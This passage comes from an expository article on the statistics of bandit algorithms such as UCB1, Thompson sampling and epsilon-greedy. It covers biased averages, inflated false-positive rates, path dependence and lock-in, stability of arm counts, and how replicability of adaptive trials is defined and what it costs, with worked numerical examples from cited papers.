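| One of m tied for best | T / m | proportional to SE / f(T) |
| Uniquely best | nearly T | smaller than SE² |

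On the news site from the first section, politics has a true click rate of 15 per cent and sports 10 per cent. The formulas imply that after a million visitors, UCB1 has shown sports about 11,000 times. The average for sports then has a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points and a bias of about 0.03 points, so the random error from having few showings is a bigger problem than the bias. Politics gets nearly all the other showings whether its average is slightly too high or too low, so that average is practically unbiased.

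If both articles had a click rate of 15 per cent, UCB1 would switch between them as their averages fluctuated. Each would be shown about 500,000 times, and the bias would still be about 7 per cent of the standard error. That is slightly less than for sports in the first example, but more surprising, because an analyst would not expect any systematic error in such a large sample.

Exact ties are rare in practice, so it matters how close two arms must be to behave as if they were tied. Wang and colleagues conjecture that the gap between them must be much smaller than f(T)/√T. After a million decisions under UCB1, that is a gap of much less than half a percentage point.

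### Effects on statistical tests

A biased average also distorts tests. Suppose an analyst uses a one-sided test at the 5 per cent level to check whether an arm's true mean is lower than some target. If the true mean equals the target, the test should raise a false alarm 5 per cent of the time. Wang and colleagues consider UCB1 choosing among three tied arms with a reward standard deviation of 0.99. Their formula gives a false-alarm rate of 6.8 per cent after 1,000 decisions and still about 6.6 per cent after 10,000.

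A test for whether the mean is higher than the target gives too few false positives, at a rate of about 3.2 per cent in the same example. A two-sided test looks for a difference in either direction, so the two errors approximately cancel and the false positive rate stays close to 5 per cent.

These figures come from a formula for normally distributed rewards, and the distortion is proportional to the standard deviation. A reward that is either 0 or 1, such as a click, has a standard deviation of at most 0.5. If the formula also held for clicks, 6.8 per cent would fall to at most 5.9 per cent. Wang and colleagues suggest shifting the cut-off of a one-sided test to offset the bias, but the right shift depends on how many arms tie for best, which the analyst usually doesn't know.

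### The trade-off between regret and bias

A designer can reduce the bias by choosing an f(t) that grows faster, but the algorithm then explores more. For the algorithms that Wang and colleagues study, regret is proportional to f(T)², and the standardized bias of any arm that is not uniquely best is proportional to 1/f(T), so halving that bias quadruples the regret. On the news site with click rates of 15 and 10 per cent, the formula gives UCB1 a loss of about 550 clicks per million visitors. Doubling f(t) would halve the standardized bias for sports and raise the loss to about 2,200 clicks.

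UCB1's bias fades slowly because its regret is logarithmic. The proof does not cover Thompson sampling, epsilon-greedy or algorithms that use context.

### False positives in simulated and real experiments

For Thompson sampling, simulations show much larger errors. Williams, Nogas and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Statistical Analysis of Data Collected by a Bandit Algorithm*, simulated 5,000 experiments with 785 participants each. The two arms were identical, with a success rate of 50 per cent. A standard two-sided test for a difference between the arms, set to the 5 per cent level, gave these false-positive rates:

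| How the experiment assigned participants | False positives |
|---|---|
| Equal random assignment | 5.0% |
| Epsilon-greedy, ε = 0.1 | 6.3% |
| Thompson sampling | 13.4% |

Under Thompson sampling, both arms' averages were about 2 percentage points too low. Because the two biases were nearly equal, the estimated difference between the arms averaged close to zero over all experiments. In a single experiment, however, usually only one arm's average got stuck at a low value. The typical gap between the two averages was 6.2 percentage points, compared with 2.8 under equal assignment. The two-sided test therefore gave too many false positives even though neither arm had an advantage overall. Weighting the rewards to correct the averages (see "Estimating effects from data the algorithm chose") removed most of the bias but lowered the false-positive rate only to 11.0 per cent.

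Williams and colleagues also simulated arms with true success rates of 55 and 45 per cent. Under Thompson sampling, the estimate for the better arm was almost correct, at 54.7 per cent, but the estimate for the worse arm was 40.5 per cent, so the estimated difference was about 14 points instead of 10. Even so, the test detected the difference in only 56 per cent of experiments, compared with 81 per cent under equal assignment, because so few participants got the worse arm. Epsilon-greedy led to fewer false positives than Thompson sampling, but the test detected the difference in only 39 per cent of experiments.

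More recent simulations show a similar problem in one-sided tests. In one case with identical arms, reported by Li, Rafferty and colleagues (2026) in *A Statistically Reliable Optimization Framework for Bandit Experiments in Scientific Discovery*, a test at the 5 per cent level had a false-positive rate of 10.8 per cent. The size of the error varied with the arms' shared true mean, so no single adjusted cut-off works for every experiment. Deriving the cut-off from simulations of the same algorithm on identical arms reduced the rate to 4.9 per cent.

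Williams and colleagues had also used Thompson sampling in three university courses, where students rated the help they received with homework problems. In one course, 60 students got a worked solution (average rating 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1), 6 got a hint (0.58) and 2 got only the answer (0.25). By the end, the algorithm chose the worked solution almost every time, although the difference in ratings between the worked solution and the answer alone was not statistically significant (p = 0.083). The algorithm counted each rating ten times, so it reacted more strongly to early results than ordinary Thompson sampling would. The 0.25 may be accurate or may reflect two unusually dissatisfied students, and the algorithm was no longer collecting enough ratings of the other options to find out.

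## How early chance results send identical runs in different directions

In the course just described, the algorithm might have kept offering answers alone for the rest of the term if two students had rated them more generously. Researchers call this path dependence, meaning that runs of the same program in the same unchanging environment end up with different policies because a few early results differed. How far and how long the runs diverge depends on how the algorithm explores and how much the arms differ.

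### Permanent lock-in

As the first section showed, the greedy rule can permanently stop choosing the better arm after one bad result. This can happen even when both arms give random rewards. Suppose arm A gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6, arm B gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5, and both otherwise give 0. With probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, A gives 0 on its first trial and B gives 1. B's average may fall later, but it can never reach 0, where A's average stays, so the rule never returns to A.

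Other runs also settle on B, but more slowly. With probability 0.2 both arms fail, and the rule then tosses a coin between them until one succeeds. The first success comes from B with probability 0.5/(0.6 + 0.5) = 5/11, and B then stays ahead permanently. Together, these two routes account for 29 per cent of runs. The total share that settles on B is somewhat higher, because it includes some runs in which both arms succeed at first. Each run that settles on B loses 0.1 per decision on average for as long as it lasts, because it collects new data only about B.

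The runs that lock onto A have no better evidence than the runs that lock onto B. With probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, A pays and B fails, so the rule abandons B after a single trial and settles on the right arm by luck.

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, describe the same mechanism in people and organisations. They call it the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and then avoided cold ones too. Learners who repeat what has worked develop a bias against options that at first look worse than they are. Denrell and March argue that this bias is strongest against risky and new options, so a learner can appear to dislike risk or change without actually disliking either.

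The greedy rule tends to abandon risky options. If B pays exactly 0.5 every time, while A still pays 1 with probability 0.6, the rule drops A for good as soon as A's failures outnumber its successes. A's successes minus its failures form a random walk that goes up with probability 0.6 and down with probability 0.4. The probability that this walk ever falls below its starting point is 0.4/0.6, so two thirds of runs end with the safe arm, although the risky one is better. If A paid with probability 0.5, making the two arms equally good on average, every run would eventually abandon A.

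According to Denrell and March, learners who adapt more slowly or less precisely make this mistake less often, but they also stay longer with options that really are poor. Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extends the argument to learners who choose a disliked option less often without dropping it entirely, as in the previous section, where this behavior produced biased averages.

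### Incomplete learning by a seller who chooses optimally

Economists found that lock-in can happen even to a decision-maker who plans ahead perfectly. Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, studied a firm that does not know the demand for its product and treated each possible price as an arm. Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010), in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, summarise the result as showing that even a seller who follows the optimal policy may never fully learn the demand. The policy is optimal for discounted profit, in which later earnings count for less. An experiment costs money now and pays off later, so at some point another trial is no longer worth its cost, even though the seller may still be wrong about demand. This is usually called incomplete learning, a phrase that McLennan used in 1984.

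Suppose a seller can charge each of two successive customers either 1 or 0.52. Every customer will pay 0.52, but only an unknown share λ will pay 1, and the seller starts out treating all values of λ as equally likely. Loginova and Taylor (2006) solve this problem in *Price Experimentation with Strategic Buyers*. With these numbers, the seller should charge the first customer 1. That brings in 0.50 on average, 0.02 less than the lower price would, but the seller learns about λ from the customer's response. After a sale, the seller should charge 1 again. After a refusal, the seller's estimate of λ falls to 1/3, and the seller should charge 0.52.

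If the true λ is 0.9, the high price is much better, but for one seller in ten the first customer refuses it, and the seller lowers the price to 0.52. Everybody buys at 0.52 whatever λ is, so further sales at that price would not reveal the mistake. A seller expecting more customers would experiment for longer, but one who discounts future profits might still stop too early.

Harrison and colleagues examine a seller who keeps adjusting the price and can still stop learning. The seller knows that the probability of a sale at price p is either 1.4 − 0.9p or 0.8 − 0.3p. Writing q for the probability that the second formula is true, the price that earns most from the next customer is

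p = (1.4 − 0.6q) / (1.8 − 1.2q)

If early sales happen to bring q to 2/3, this price is exactly 1. At a price of 1, both formulas give a 50 per cent chance of a sale, so neither a sale nor a refusal is evidence for either formula. q therefore stays at 2/3 and the price stays at 1. The best price is 0.78 under one formula and 1.33 under the other, so the seller loses 6 to 8 per cent of revenue for as long as this continues. Harrison and colleagues show that prices can drift towards such a point and stay there. If the seller uses only prices at which the two formulas differ by some minimum amount, q approaches the truth exponentially fast.

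*Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters* (Easley and Kiefer, 1988) gives a more general version of this result. Under broad conditions, a learner's beliefs converge, but not always to the truth, and complete learning is optimal only in some cases.

### Equal arms and unequal shares

Thompson sampling keeps trying every arm, but its runs can still diverge widely. Kalvit and Zeevi prove this for two arms that always give a reward of 1, so any difference between runs comes from the algorithm's own random draws.

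After n₁ pulls, all of them successes, the distribution for arm 1 is Beta(n₁ + 1, 1), whose density is (n₁ + 1)·θ^(n₁). The chance that the value drawn for arm 2 is smaller than θ is θ^(n₂ + 1). The probability that the algorithm picks arm 1 is therefore

P(arm 1) = ∫₀¹ (n₁ + 1) · θ^(n₁) · θ^(n₂ + 1) dθ = (n₁ + 1) / (n₁ + n₂ + 2)

A Pólya urn is a standard model of self-reinforcing chance. The urn starts with one red and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back and adds another of the same colour, so drawing a colour makes it more likely to be drawn next time.

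Over three pulls, the probability of choosing arm 1 every time is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/4. Choosing it twice and then arm 2 has probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, and so do the other two orders, which again makes 1/4 in total. By symmetry, one pull and no pulls also have probability 1/4 each. The same pattern holds for any length. A particular sequence of n pulls, m of them of arm 1, has probability m!(n − m)!/(n + 1)!, and there are n!/(m!(n − m)!) such sequences. The product is

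P(arm 1 gets m of n pulls) = 1 / (n + 1)

After 10,000 pulls, each arm is equally likely to have received any number of them from 0 to 10,000. In about one run in five, one of the two arms gets less than a tenth of the pulls, even though both have perfect records.

Early pulls matter most. If the first pull goes to arm 1, the probability of choosing that arm next rises from 1/2 to 2/3, whereas the thousandth pull changes the probability by less than 0.001. Pulls are self-reinforcing because the algorithm starts by assuming that all success rates are equally likely. An arm's estimated success rate is 2/3 after one success and 0.99 after 100 successes, so the arm with more pulls has the higher estimate even though neither arm has ever failed.

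If neither arm ever gives a reward, the effect reverses. The less-tried arm looks better because it has fewer failures, and the probability of choosing arm 1 becomes (n₂ + 1)/(n₁ + n₂ + 2). Each pull of an arm makes another pull of that arm less likely, so the arms' shares of pulls even out. Kalvit and Zeevi prove that the variance of arm 1's share after n pulls is at most 1/(4n), so after 10,000 pulls its standard deviation is at most half a percentage point.

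Real rewards lie between these two extremes, and the proof does not cover that range, so Kalvit and Zeevi simulated equal arms with random rewards in 20,000 runs of 10,000 pulls each. Under UCB1, each arm's share of the pulls clustered around one half. Under Thompson sampling, an arm's share ranged from almost none to almost all, and the distribution of shares quickly approached uniform as the arms' common success rate rose from 0.

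An uneven split between equally good arms doesn't reduce reward, so it doesn't show up in regret. It can still matter a great deal to whatever the arms represent. Kalvit and Zeevi mention platforms that assign similar tasks to a pool of workers. Under Thompson sampling, two equally able workers could receive very different amounts of work because of a few random draws in their first days.

### How UCB1 evens out the shares

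UCB1 has no such tendency because its bonus is larger for the arm with fewer pulls. Suppose the better arm has received a share s of n pulls and its mean exceeds the other's by Δ. UCB1 keeps the two scores close together, so in a long run the larger bonus of the worse arm must make up for the gap:

Δ = √(2 ln n / n) · (1/√(1 − s) − 1/√s)

With Δ = 0, the only solution is s = 1/2. Kalvit and Zeevi prove that the actual share approaches the solution of this equation in practically every run, whether the gap is large, small or zero. For long runs it gives these approximate shares for the better arm:

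| Gap between the arms | After 10,000 decisions | After 1,000,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.01 | 58% | 89% |
| 0.1 | 91% | 99.8% |

Individual runs scatter around these values, and the scatter shrinks slowly, roughly in proportion to √(ln ln n / ln n) when the arms are equal. That quantity falls by only about a tenth between 10,000 and a million decisions. Kalvit and Zeevi suspect that earlier researchers wrongly concluded that UCB1's shares had no fixed limit because the spread in their simulations shrank so slowly.

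### Stable arms

Statisticians have a precise term for an arm whose pull count depends less and less on luck. Let N(T) be the number of times the algorithm has pulled the arm after T decisions. The arm is stable if there is a sequence of fixed numbers n*(T), the same for every run, such that

N(T) / n*(T) → 1 in probability as T → ∞

"In probability" means that for any tolerance, say 1 per cent, the chance that the ratio is off by more than that shrinks to zero. In *On Instability of Minimax Optimal Optimism-Based Bandit Algorithms*, Praharaj and Khamaru (2025) trace the idea to a 1982 paper by Lai and Wei. Praharaj and Khamaru also require n*(T) to grow without limit, and they call an algorithm stable if all its arms are stable.

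An arm can be stable even if it gets a small share of the pulls. Under UCB1, a clearly worse arm gets a share that shrinks toward zero as the run gets longer, but it is stable because it gets nearly the same number of pulls in every long run of the same length. Under Thompson sampling with two arms that always give a reward, each arm gets half the pulls on average over many runs, but neither is stable because the split varies from run to run, even when the runs are long.

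Stability lets an analyst treat the arm's average almost like an average from ordinary data. Averages are biased when luck affects how often an arm is pulled. If the number of pulls is nearly fixed, this effect disappears in long runs, and the error of the average, measured in standard errors, follows the normal distribution. Praharaj and Khamaru describe stability as sufficient, and essentially necessary, for the usual normal approximation.

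### Which arms are stable under Thompson sampling

Han (2026), in *Thompson Sampling*, shows that when the algorithm uses normal distributions in place of Beta distributions, an arm is stable if and only if it is inferior or is the only best arm. If several arms tie for best, their shares remain random however long the run lasts.

For an inferior arm with a gap of Δ, the number of pulls in a long run is close to

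N(T) ≈ 2σ² ln T / Δ²

where σ is the standard deviation of a single reward. With σ = 1, Δ = 1 and 10,000 decisions, this comes to about 18 pulls. Halder, Pan and Khamaru (2025), in *Stable Thompson Sampling*, ran this case 10,000 times, and the worse arm's pull counts clustered around that value. When they made the two arms equal, the shares were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1.

After T decisions, luck makes the averages of two tied arms differ by something on the order of 1/√T. Thompson sampling's random draws scatter around the averages by a similar amount, so luck continues to influence its choices however much data it has. By contrast, UCB1's bonuses exceed the typical effect of luck on the averages by a factor that grows with √(ln T), so luck eventually has little influence on its choices. Han proposes this comparison as a general principle: an arm is stable when chance in the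 rewards has a negligible effect on how often the algorithm pulls it.

The principle also explains why some relatives of UCB1 are unstable. An algorithm called MOSS replaces the bonus with

√( max(0, ln(T / (K·n))) / n )

for K arms and an arm with n pulls. The bonus reaches zero once an arm has had its equal share of T/K pulls. With two arms and 10,000 decisions, this happens at 5,000 pulls, where UCB1 would still add up to 0.06. In return, MOSS achieves the best possible worst-case regret, without UCB1's extra logarithmic factor. Praharaj and Khamaru prove that MOSS and eight similar algorithms are unstable, and leave open whether any algorithm can combine stability with this level of regret. For Thompson sampling, Halder and colleagues and *Optimism Stabilizes Thompson Sampling for Adaptive Inference* (2026) restore stability by adding exploration, as the section "When repeating the same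 trial gives a different answer" explains.

When several arms tie for best, Han describes their random shares with a pair of equations for each arm's share and its accumulated luck. The share moves towards the current probability of choosing the arm, which depends on both the share and the luck. The distribution of shares depends only on how many arms tie for best, not on their common mean or on how noisy the rewards are.

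Han's equations also imply that, with noisy rewards, the share keeps wandering within a single run, whereas in the Pólya urn each run settles on its own final share. The wandering slows over time, so the share tends to move about as much between 1,000 and 10,000 decisions as between 10,000 and 100,000. An early lead can therefore reverse, though on a live site this may take longer than the site stays in operation.

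### Confidence intervals for unstable arms

Because Han's theory describes the randomness exactly, it also allows an analyst to allow for it. For a stable arm, the error of the average in standard errors (the Z-statistic of the previous section) falls between −1.96 and 1.96 in 95 per cent of long runs. Han simulated the corresponding limits for tied arms:

| Best arms | Lower limit | Median | Upper limit |
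|---|---|---|---|
| One | −1.96 | 0 | 1.96 |
| Two tied | −2.57 | −0.22 | 1.90 |
| Three tied | −2.52 | −0.30 | 1.84 |

Averages of tied arms are more often too low than too high, and most of the large errors are on the low side. For two tied arms, a 95 per cent interval for the true mean should therefore run from 1.90 standard errors below the average to 2.57 above it. For an arm with an average of 0.50 and a standard error of 0.01, this interval is 0.481 to 0.526. Judging by Han's simulated distribution, the ordinary interval of 1.96 standard errors on each side would contain the true mean only about 90 per cent of the time.

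The formula printed in Han's paper adds the two limits to the average, but solving for the true mean requires subtracting them. Adding them puts the longer side of the interval below the average and, under the same simulated distribution, would lower coverage to roughly 92 per cent.

Han tested the method on four arms with two tied for best and on five arms with three tied, with 20,000 decisions per run. The new intervals reached the intended coverage for all arms, while ordinary intervals fell well short for the tied arms. But each test had only 100 runs, too few to distinguish 95 per cent coverage from 92 per cent.

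To use these intervals, an analyst has to know how many arms tie for best, which can seldom be learned from the data. The theory also assumes Thompson sampling with normal distributions. Han calls a full description of stability an open question for the Beta version, which websites would use for clicks.

### When early luck stops mattering

The effects of early luck fade when one arm is clearly better than the others and the algorithm explores enough to detect this. Neither condition is enough alone. The greedy rule fails on arms with reward probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, despite the clear gap, because it stops exploring. Thompson sampling keeps exploring, but when two arms tie for best, more data can't reveal a difference between them.

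Epsilon-greedy with ε = 0.1 shows how the two conditions work together. In a run that begins with A failing and B succeeding, the algorithm still tries A about once every 20 decisions. A's average moves towards 0.6 and B's towards 0.5, so A eventually takes the lead and keeps it. The algorithm then chooses A except in the 5 per cent of decisions where it picks B at random. Two runs that began with opposite results therefore end up following nearly the same policy.

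Whether a gap is clear depends on how long the run has lasted. Kalvit and Zeevi note that under some versions of Thompson sampling, simulations still show each arm's share of decisions varying randomly between runs when the gap is about 1/√n, where n is the number of decisions. After a million decisions, that is a tenth of a percentage point. Two articles with click rates of 10 and 10.1 per cent would therefore behave like tied arms for most of a typical news site's experiments, and which got more readers would be largely a matter of chance.

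Even with a large gap, these results describe nearly all long runs, but not every one. Han points out that many algorithms with low average regret have rare runs that are far worse than typical. In some variants of Thompson sampling, a typical run pulls the inferior arm very few times, but a small number of runs stay with that arm for so long that the average over all runs is much higher.

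## When repeating the same trial gives a different answer

Scientists trust a finding more when a second team repeats the study with new participants and gets a similar result. If an online decision algorithm assigns the treatments, the second team also runs the algorithm afresh, and it may settle on a different policy. Zhang and colleagues show that two very large trials of the same treatment in the same population can then reach opposite conclusions, even if neither team makes a mistake.

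*Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* (Ghosh, Gullapalli and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes reproducibility, getting consistent results from the same data and computations, from replicability, getting consistent results from new data. A team that logs everything can reproduce its own analysis exactly, but a second trial might still contradict the result.

### A trial with two decisions

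In the example that Zhang and colleagues use, an algorithm makes two decisions for each participant, such as whether to send a message. Without the treatment, the mean reward is 0. With it, the mean is still 0 at step 1 but −0.25 at step 2, which imitates people who grow tired of an app. Individual rewards vary around these means with a standard deviation of 1. At step 1, a fair coin decides for each person. The algorithm then pools everyone's results and sets a single probability p of treatment for step 2. In a large trial, the average reward over both steps is therefore close to

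½ · (0 − 0.25 · p) = −0.125 · p

Epsilon-greedy favours whichever group had the higher average at step 1, which is a matter of chance because the treatment does nothing at that step. With ε = 0.1, p is 0.95 in half of all trials, giving an average reward of about −0.119, and 0.05 in the other half, giving about −0.006. Using a fair coin at both steps would give −0.0625. One team could therefore report that the algorithm does 0.056 worse than a coin, while another reports that it does 0.056 better.

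A larger trial shrinks the chance difference between the groups, but epsilon-greedy uses only the sign of that difference. With 100,000 participants, the difference is typically around 0.006, and it changes p as much as a difference of 1 would.

Thompson sampling does take the size of the difference into account, but only relative to the remaining uncertainty. With n participants, both the difference due to chance and the uncertainty are about 2/√n, so their ratio Z follows a standard normal distribution however large n is. The algorithm treats with probability p = Φ(Z), where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal value falls below z. Every value of p between 0 and 1 is therefore equally likely, and the average reward can fall anywhere between −0.125 and 0.

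Zhang and colleagues simulated 500 trials of 100,000 people with each algorithm, and the average rewards did not converge to one value. The usual standard error for 200,000 rewards is about 0.002, so a team running any one of these trials would have believed its average was very precise.

Enrolling more people in a trial that pools its data does not make the result more repeatable, because they all share one learner and the trial still contains a single run of the algorithm. If each person had a separate learner, lucky and unlucky runs would average out within the trial and all large trials would give about the same result, but each learner would have very little data.

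Each team's average correctly describes its own trial but doesn't reliably predict how the same app would perform elsewhere, which a health service wants to know before adopting it. Zhang and colleagues take the average over all possible trials, −0.0625, as the true value to estimate. But under epsilon-greedy, no single rollout with pooled data would produce that value either, so a better estimate alone would not make the app's performance predictable.

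### A model with the wrong shape

In the second example, the environment stays the same over time but the algorithm uses too simple a model. Each person's context is a number x, with all values between 0 and 1 equally likely. The true effect of treatment is

effect(x) = 1/3 − 2x + 2x²

Treatment helps people with x near 0 or 1, by up to 1/3, and harms people in the middle, by up to 1/6. The algorithm fits a straight line to this U-shaped curve. After a first step in which fair coin flips decide who is treated, the best-fitting line is flat at zero, because the curve is symmetric and its benefits and harms cancel. In any actual trial, chance tilts the line a little, and epsilon-greedy then favours treatment wherever the line is above zero.

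Suppose the line rises in one trial and falls in another, crossing zero at x = 1/2 in both. With ε = 0.1, the first trial treats 95 per cent of the people above 1/2 at step 2 and 5 per cent of those below. The second does the opposite. After each trial, the analysts fit a straight line to the data from both steps to estimate how the treatment effect varies with x. In the first trial, nearly three quarters of the treated people have x above 1/2, where the true curve rises, so the fitted effect goes from about −0.08 at x = 0 to 0.05 at x = 1. In the second trial, it goes from 0.05 to −0.08. The analysts would therefore recommend the treatment for people with high x after the first trial, but for people with low x after the second.

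When Zhang and colleagues simulated this example, the estimated effect at x = 0 varied widely between trials of 100,000 people. It varied almost as much between trials of a million people.

### When the failure occurs

Both examples involve a tie when the algorithm learns. If the treatment had already lowered the reward by 0.25 at step 1, a trial of 100,000 people would have measured an effect about 40 standard errors from zero, and almost every trial would have set p to 0.05. The failure also requires a rule that can turn a tiny difference in the data into a large difference in the policy.

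Even then, the analysis goes wrong only if the algorithm's designers or the analysts assumed something false. If the treatment had no effect at step 2 either, p would still vary from trial to trial, but the average reward would be about 0 in every trial. An analyst who estimates the step-2 effect from step-2 data alone gets about −0.25 in every trial, because even the smaller group has about 5,000 people. An analyst who wrongly assumes the effect is the same at both steps and pools the data gets −0.16 in half of the trials and −0.02 in the other half.

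Zhang and colleagues argue that wrong assumptions are normal in health research. People's responses change over time, and designers choose simple models because the data are noisy. Trials funded by the US National Institutes of Health must also register their main analysis in advance, so a team cannot simply switch to a better model after seeing the data.

### Definitions of a replicable algorithm

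Zhang and colleagues call a bandit algorithm replicable if independent large trials on the same population lead to nearly the same policy at every step. If s and s′ are the learner states of two such trials with n people each, then for every tolerance δ > 0,

P( max over x and a of |π(a | x, s) − π(a | x, s′)| > δ ) → 0 as n → ∞

This has to hold uniformly over all populations under consideration, including the worst case. Epsilon-greedy fails this requirement because, in the two-step example, the treatment probabilities of two trials differ by 0.9 half of the time, for any n. For algorithms that meet the definition and explore enough, Zhang and colleagues prove that least-squares estimates approach the same value in every large trial, even if the analyst's model is wrong.

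Esfandiari, Kalavasis and colleagues (2023), in *Replicable Bandits*, had earlier proposed a definition that requires the two runs to pull exactly the same arms. The rewards in the two runs are independent, but the algorithm uses the same random numbers for its own draws in both. It is ρ-replicable if

P(a₁ = a₁′, a₂ = a₂′, …, a_T = a_T′) ≥ 1 − ρ

An algorithm can satisfy either definition without satisfying the other. Suppose an algorithm tosses a coin to choose one of two arms and then pulls that arm forever. Trials that share random numbers will match exactly, but two teams that use their own random numbers will pull different arms half the time. Zhang and colleagues object to the exact definition for this reason. Conversely, two trials may have treatment probabilities that differ by only 0.001. Over 14,000 decisions with shared random numbers, their choices would still differ about 14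 times, so the sequences would not match.

| Definition | What must agree between runs | How closely | Same random numbers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Policy at every step | Ever more closely as the number of people grows | No |
| Esfandiari and colleagues | Whole sequence of arms | Exactly, with probability at least 1 − ρ | Yes |
| Stable arm (previous section) | Number of pulls of the arm | Ratio approaches 1 in long runs | No |

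Komiyama, Ito and colleagues (2024), in *Replicability is Asymptotically Free in Multi-armed Bandits*, consider the exact definition useful when the same patient or student should get the same treatment in every run. But they call it a strong requirement and suggest that for statistical tests it may be enough if the number of pulls for each arm, or even just for the best one, stays the same from run to run.

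### The price of exact repetition

Esfandiari and colleagues make runs repeat exactly by using an algorithm that works in batches. Within a batch, it pulls every remaining arm the same number of times, so two runs can diverge only at the end of the batch, when it drops any arm that trails the best-performing arm by more than a threshold. If the threshold were fixed, an arm's gap could be just below it in one run and just above it in the other. The algorithm therefore draws the threshold at random from a range, and both runs use the same draw.

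If an arm's measured deficit differs by d between the two runs and the threshold's range has width w, the threshold falls between the two values with probability at most d/w. To keep this probability below ρ, d must be at most ρ·w. Chance errors shrink only with the square root of the number of pulls, so this takes about 1/ρ² times as many pulls. With K arms, more decisions can go differently, and dividing the permitted risk among them raises the factor to K²/ρ². The upper bound on regret is larger than the usual one by this factor, which is 1,600 for two arms and ρ = 0.05.

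Komiyama and colleagues separate the cost of replicability from the ordinary regret. If Δ is the gap between an arm and the best one, the arm contributes to the regret an amount of the order of

(1/Δ) · [ ln T + (K²/ρ²) · ln(K · ln T / ρ) ]

The second term in the brackets is the cost of replicability. It grows with ln ln T, which is slower than the ordinary ln T, so in a sufficiently long run it becomes negligible. This is what "asymptotically free" means in the title. For algorithms that explore first and then commit to one arm, the paper's rule of thumb is that the cost is negligible if

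ln T ≥ ln(K/ρ) / ρ²

With two arms and ρ = 0.5, this requires about 256 decisions. With ρ = 0.05, the number has more than 600 digits, so in practice a team that wants reliable repetition will always have extra regret. In two simulated problems with 10,000 decisions each, the more general of the two new algorithms had regrets of 626 and 683. The algorithm by Esfandiari and colleagues had 1,071 and 884, and UCB1, which is not replicable, had 338 and 114.

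Better algorithms cannot remove this cost entirely. Komiyama and colleagues prove that with two arms and a long enough run, any ρ-replicable algorithm must in some cases have regret of at least order 1/(ρ²Δ), ignoring logarithmic factors. If the gap can be any size, the lower bound is of order √T/ρ, a result that *Replicable Constrained Bandits* (2026) credits to Ahmadi and colleagues. *Replicable Dueling Bandits* (2026) extends the exact definition to learners that see only which of two options a user prefers, and obtains regret that also grows with √T/ρ.

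The algorithm needs fewer pulls if it only has to name a good arm at the end. *From Generative to Episodic* (2025) gives a method whose total number of pulls grows roughly in proportion to the number of arms. The method tries every arm equally often and then picks the winner at random, with probabilities that rise exponentially with the measured averages. This gradual rule is also the usual way to make policies replicable in the weaker sense of Zhang and colleagues.

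### Softmax and limits on propensities

Epsilon-greedy treats two people in opposite ways if their estimated benefits are just above and just below zero. A softmax rule, also known as Boltzmann sampling, lets the probability of treatment rise gradually instead. If d is the estimated advantage of treatment, Zhang and colleagues use

P(treat) = π_min + (1 − 2·π_min) / (1 + exp(−s · d))

where s sets the steepness and π_min is the lowest propensity that either option can have. With s = 10 and π_min = 0.05, the two-step trial with 100,000 people would usually have a p within 0.03 of 0.5, and nearly all teams would find an average reward close to −0.0625. The steepness must not grow without limit as the trial gets larger, because the curve would then approach the jump that it replaces.

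The drawback is that the algorithm keeps giving many people the worse option. If treatment truly raises the reward by 0.05, the rule above treats only 61 per cent of people, even after the algorithm has learned the effect precisely. Epsilon-greedy with the same limits would treat 95 per cent.

Zhang and colleagues measured this price in simulated trials with 50 decisions per person, in which earlier treatments changed how people responded to later ones. The results for 1,000 participants were:

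| Rule | Average reward | 95% intervals that contained the true value |
|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 0.049 | – |
| Softmax | 0.213 | 95.5% |
| Epsilon-greedy | 0.46 | 23.1% |

Softmax achieved about 40 per cent of epsilon-greedy's gain over the coin. The table's intervals for softmax use a formula that allows for the algorithm's learning, but ordinary intervals also did well, with 93.8 per cent containing the true value. The table's intervals for epsilon-greedy are ordinary ones. With 100 participants, 61.1 per cent of these intervals contained the true value, and the share fell as the trial grew. With more data, the intervals narrowed faster than the differences between trials shrank.

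In a simulation based on the toothbrushing app Oralytics, neither problem arose. Participants brushed well for an average of 94.0 seconds under softmax and 94.1 seconds under epsilon-greedy, and about 95 per cent of the intervals were correct under both. Softmax therefore protects against a failure that may never occur, and the size of its drawback also depends on the environment. Before the trial, a designer usually doesn't know whether the failure would occur or how large the drawback would be.

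Limits on propensities do not make an algorithm replicable. Epsilon-greedy with ε = 0.1 keeps all probabilities between 0.05 and 0.95 and still fails. But tighter limits do reduce the damage, because in the two-step example the average rewards of two trials can differ by at most

0.125 · (1 − 2·π_min)

This value is 0.11 for a limit of 0.05 and 0.075 for a limit of 0.2. The stricter limit of 0.2 keeps giving the worse option to at least one person in five until the trial ends. According to Zhang and colleagues, many trials of health apps still set a constant limit so that enough people get each option for the final analysis to detect an effect. The proof that estimates follow a normal distribution requires both a constant limit and a replicable algorithm.

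### Stabilized Thompson sampling

Ordinary Thompson sampling is unstable when arms tie for best, because luck in the averages is as large as the spread of its random draws. Halder and colleagues widen the spread. For an arm with n pulls, their version draws from a normal distribution with variance γ/n instead of 1/n. If two equal arms have averages that differ by Z standard errors, the probability of pulling the one with the higher average falls from Φ(|Z|) to

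P = Φ( |Z| / √γ )

As γ increases, this gets closer to 1/2 and luck in the averages has less influence on the next choice. Halder and colleagues let γ grow slowly with the length of the run and prove that every arm is then stable if at most two tie for best, so ordinary confidence intervals become valid in long runs. In 10,000 simulated runs with four arms, two of them tied, the intervals came close to the intended coverage at all levels from 75 to 99 per cent.

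Yan and Zhong, in *Optimism Stabilizes Thompson Sampling for Adaptive Inference*, prove the same for any number of tied arms and allow γ to grow as slowly as the designer likes. They also describe a second remedy, which leaves the variance alone and adds a bonus to each draw, much like the one in UCB1:

bonus = √(2β · ln T / n)

The bonus pushes tied arms back towards equal shares. The proof requires β to grow slowly with the length of the run, because Thompson sampling's random draws add noise that UCB1 does not have.

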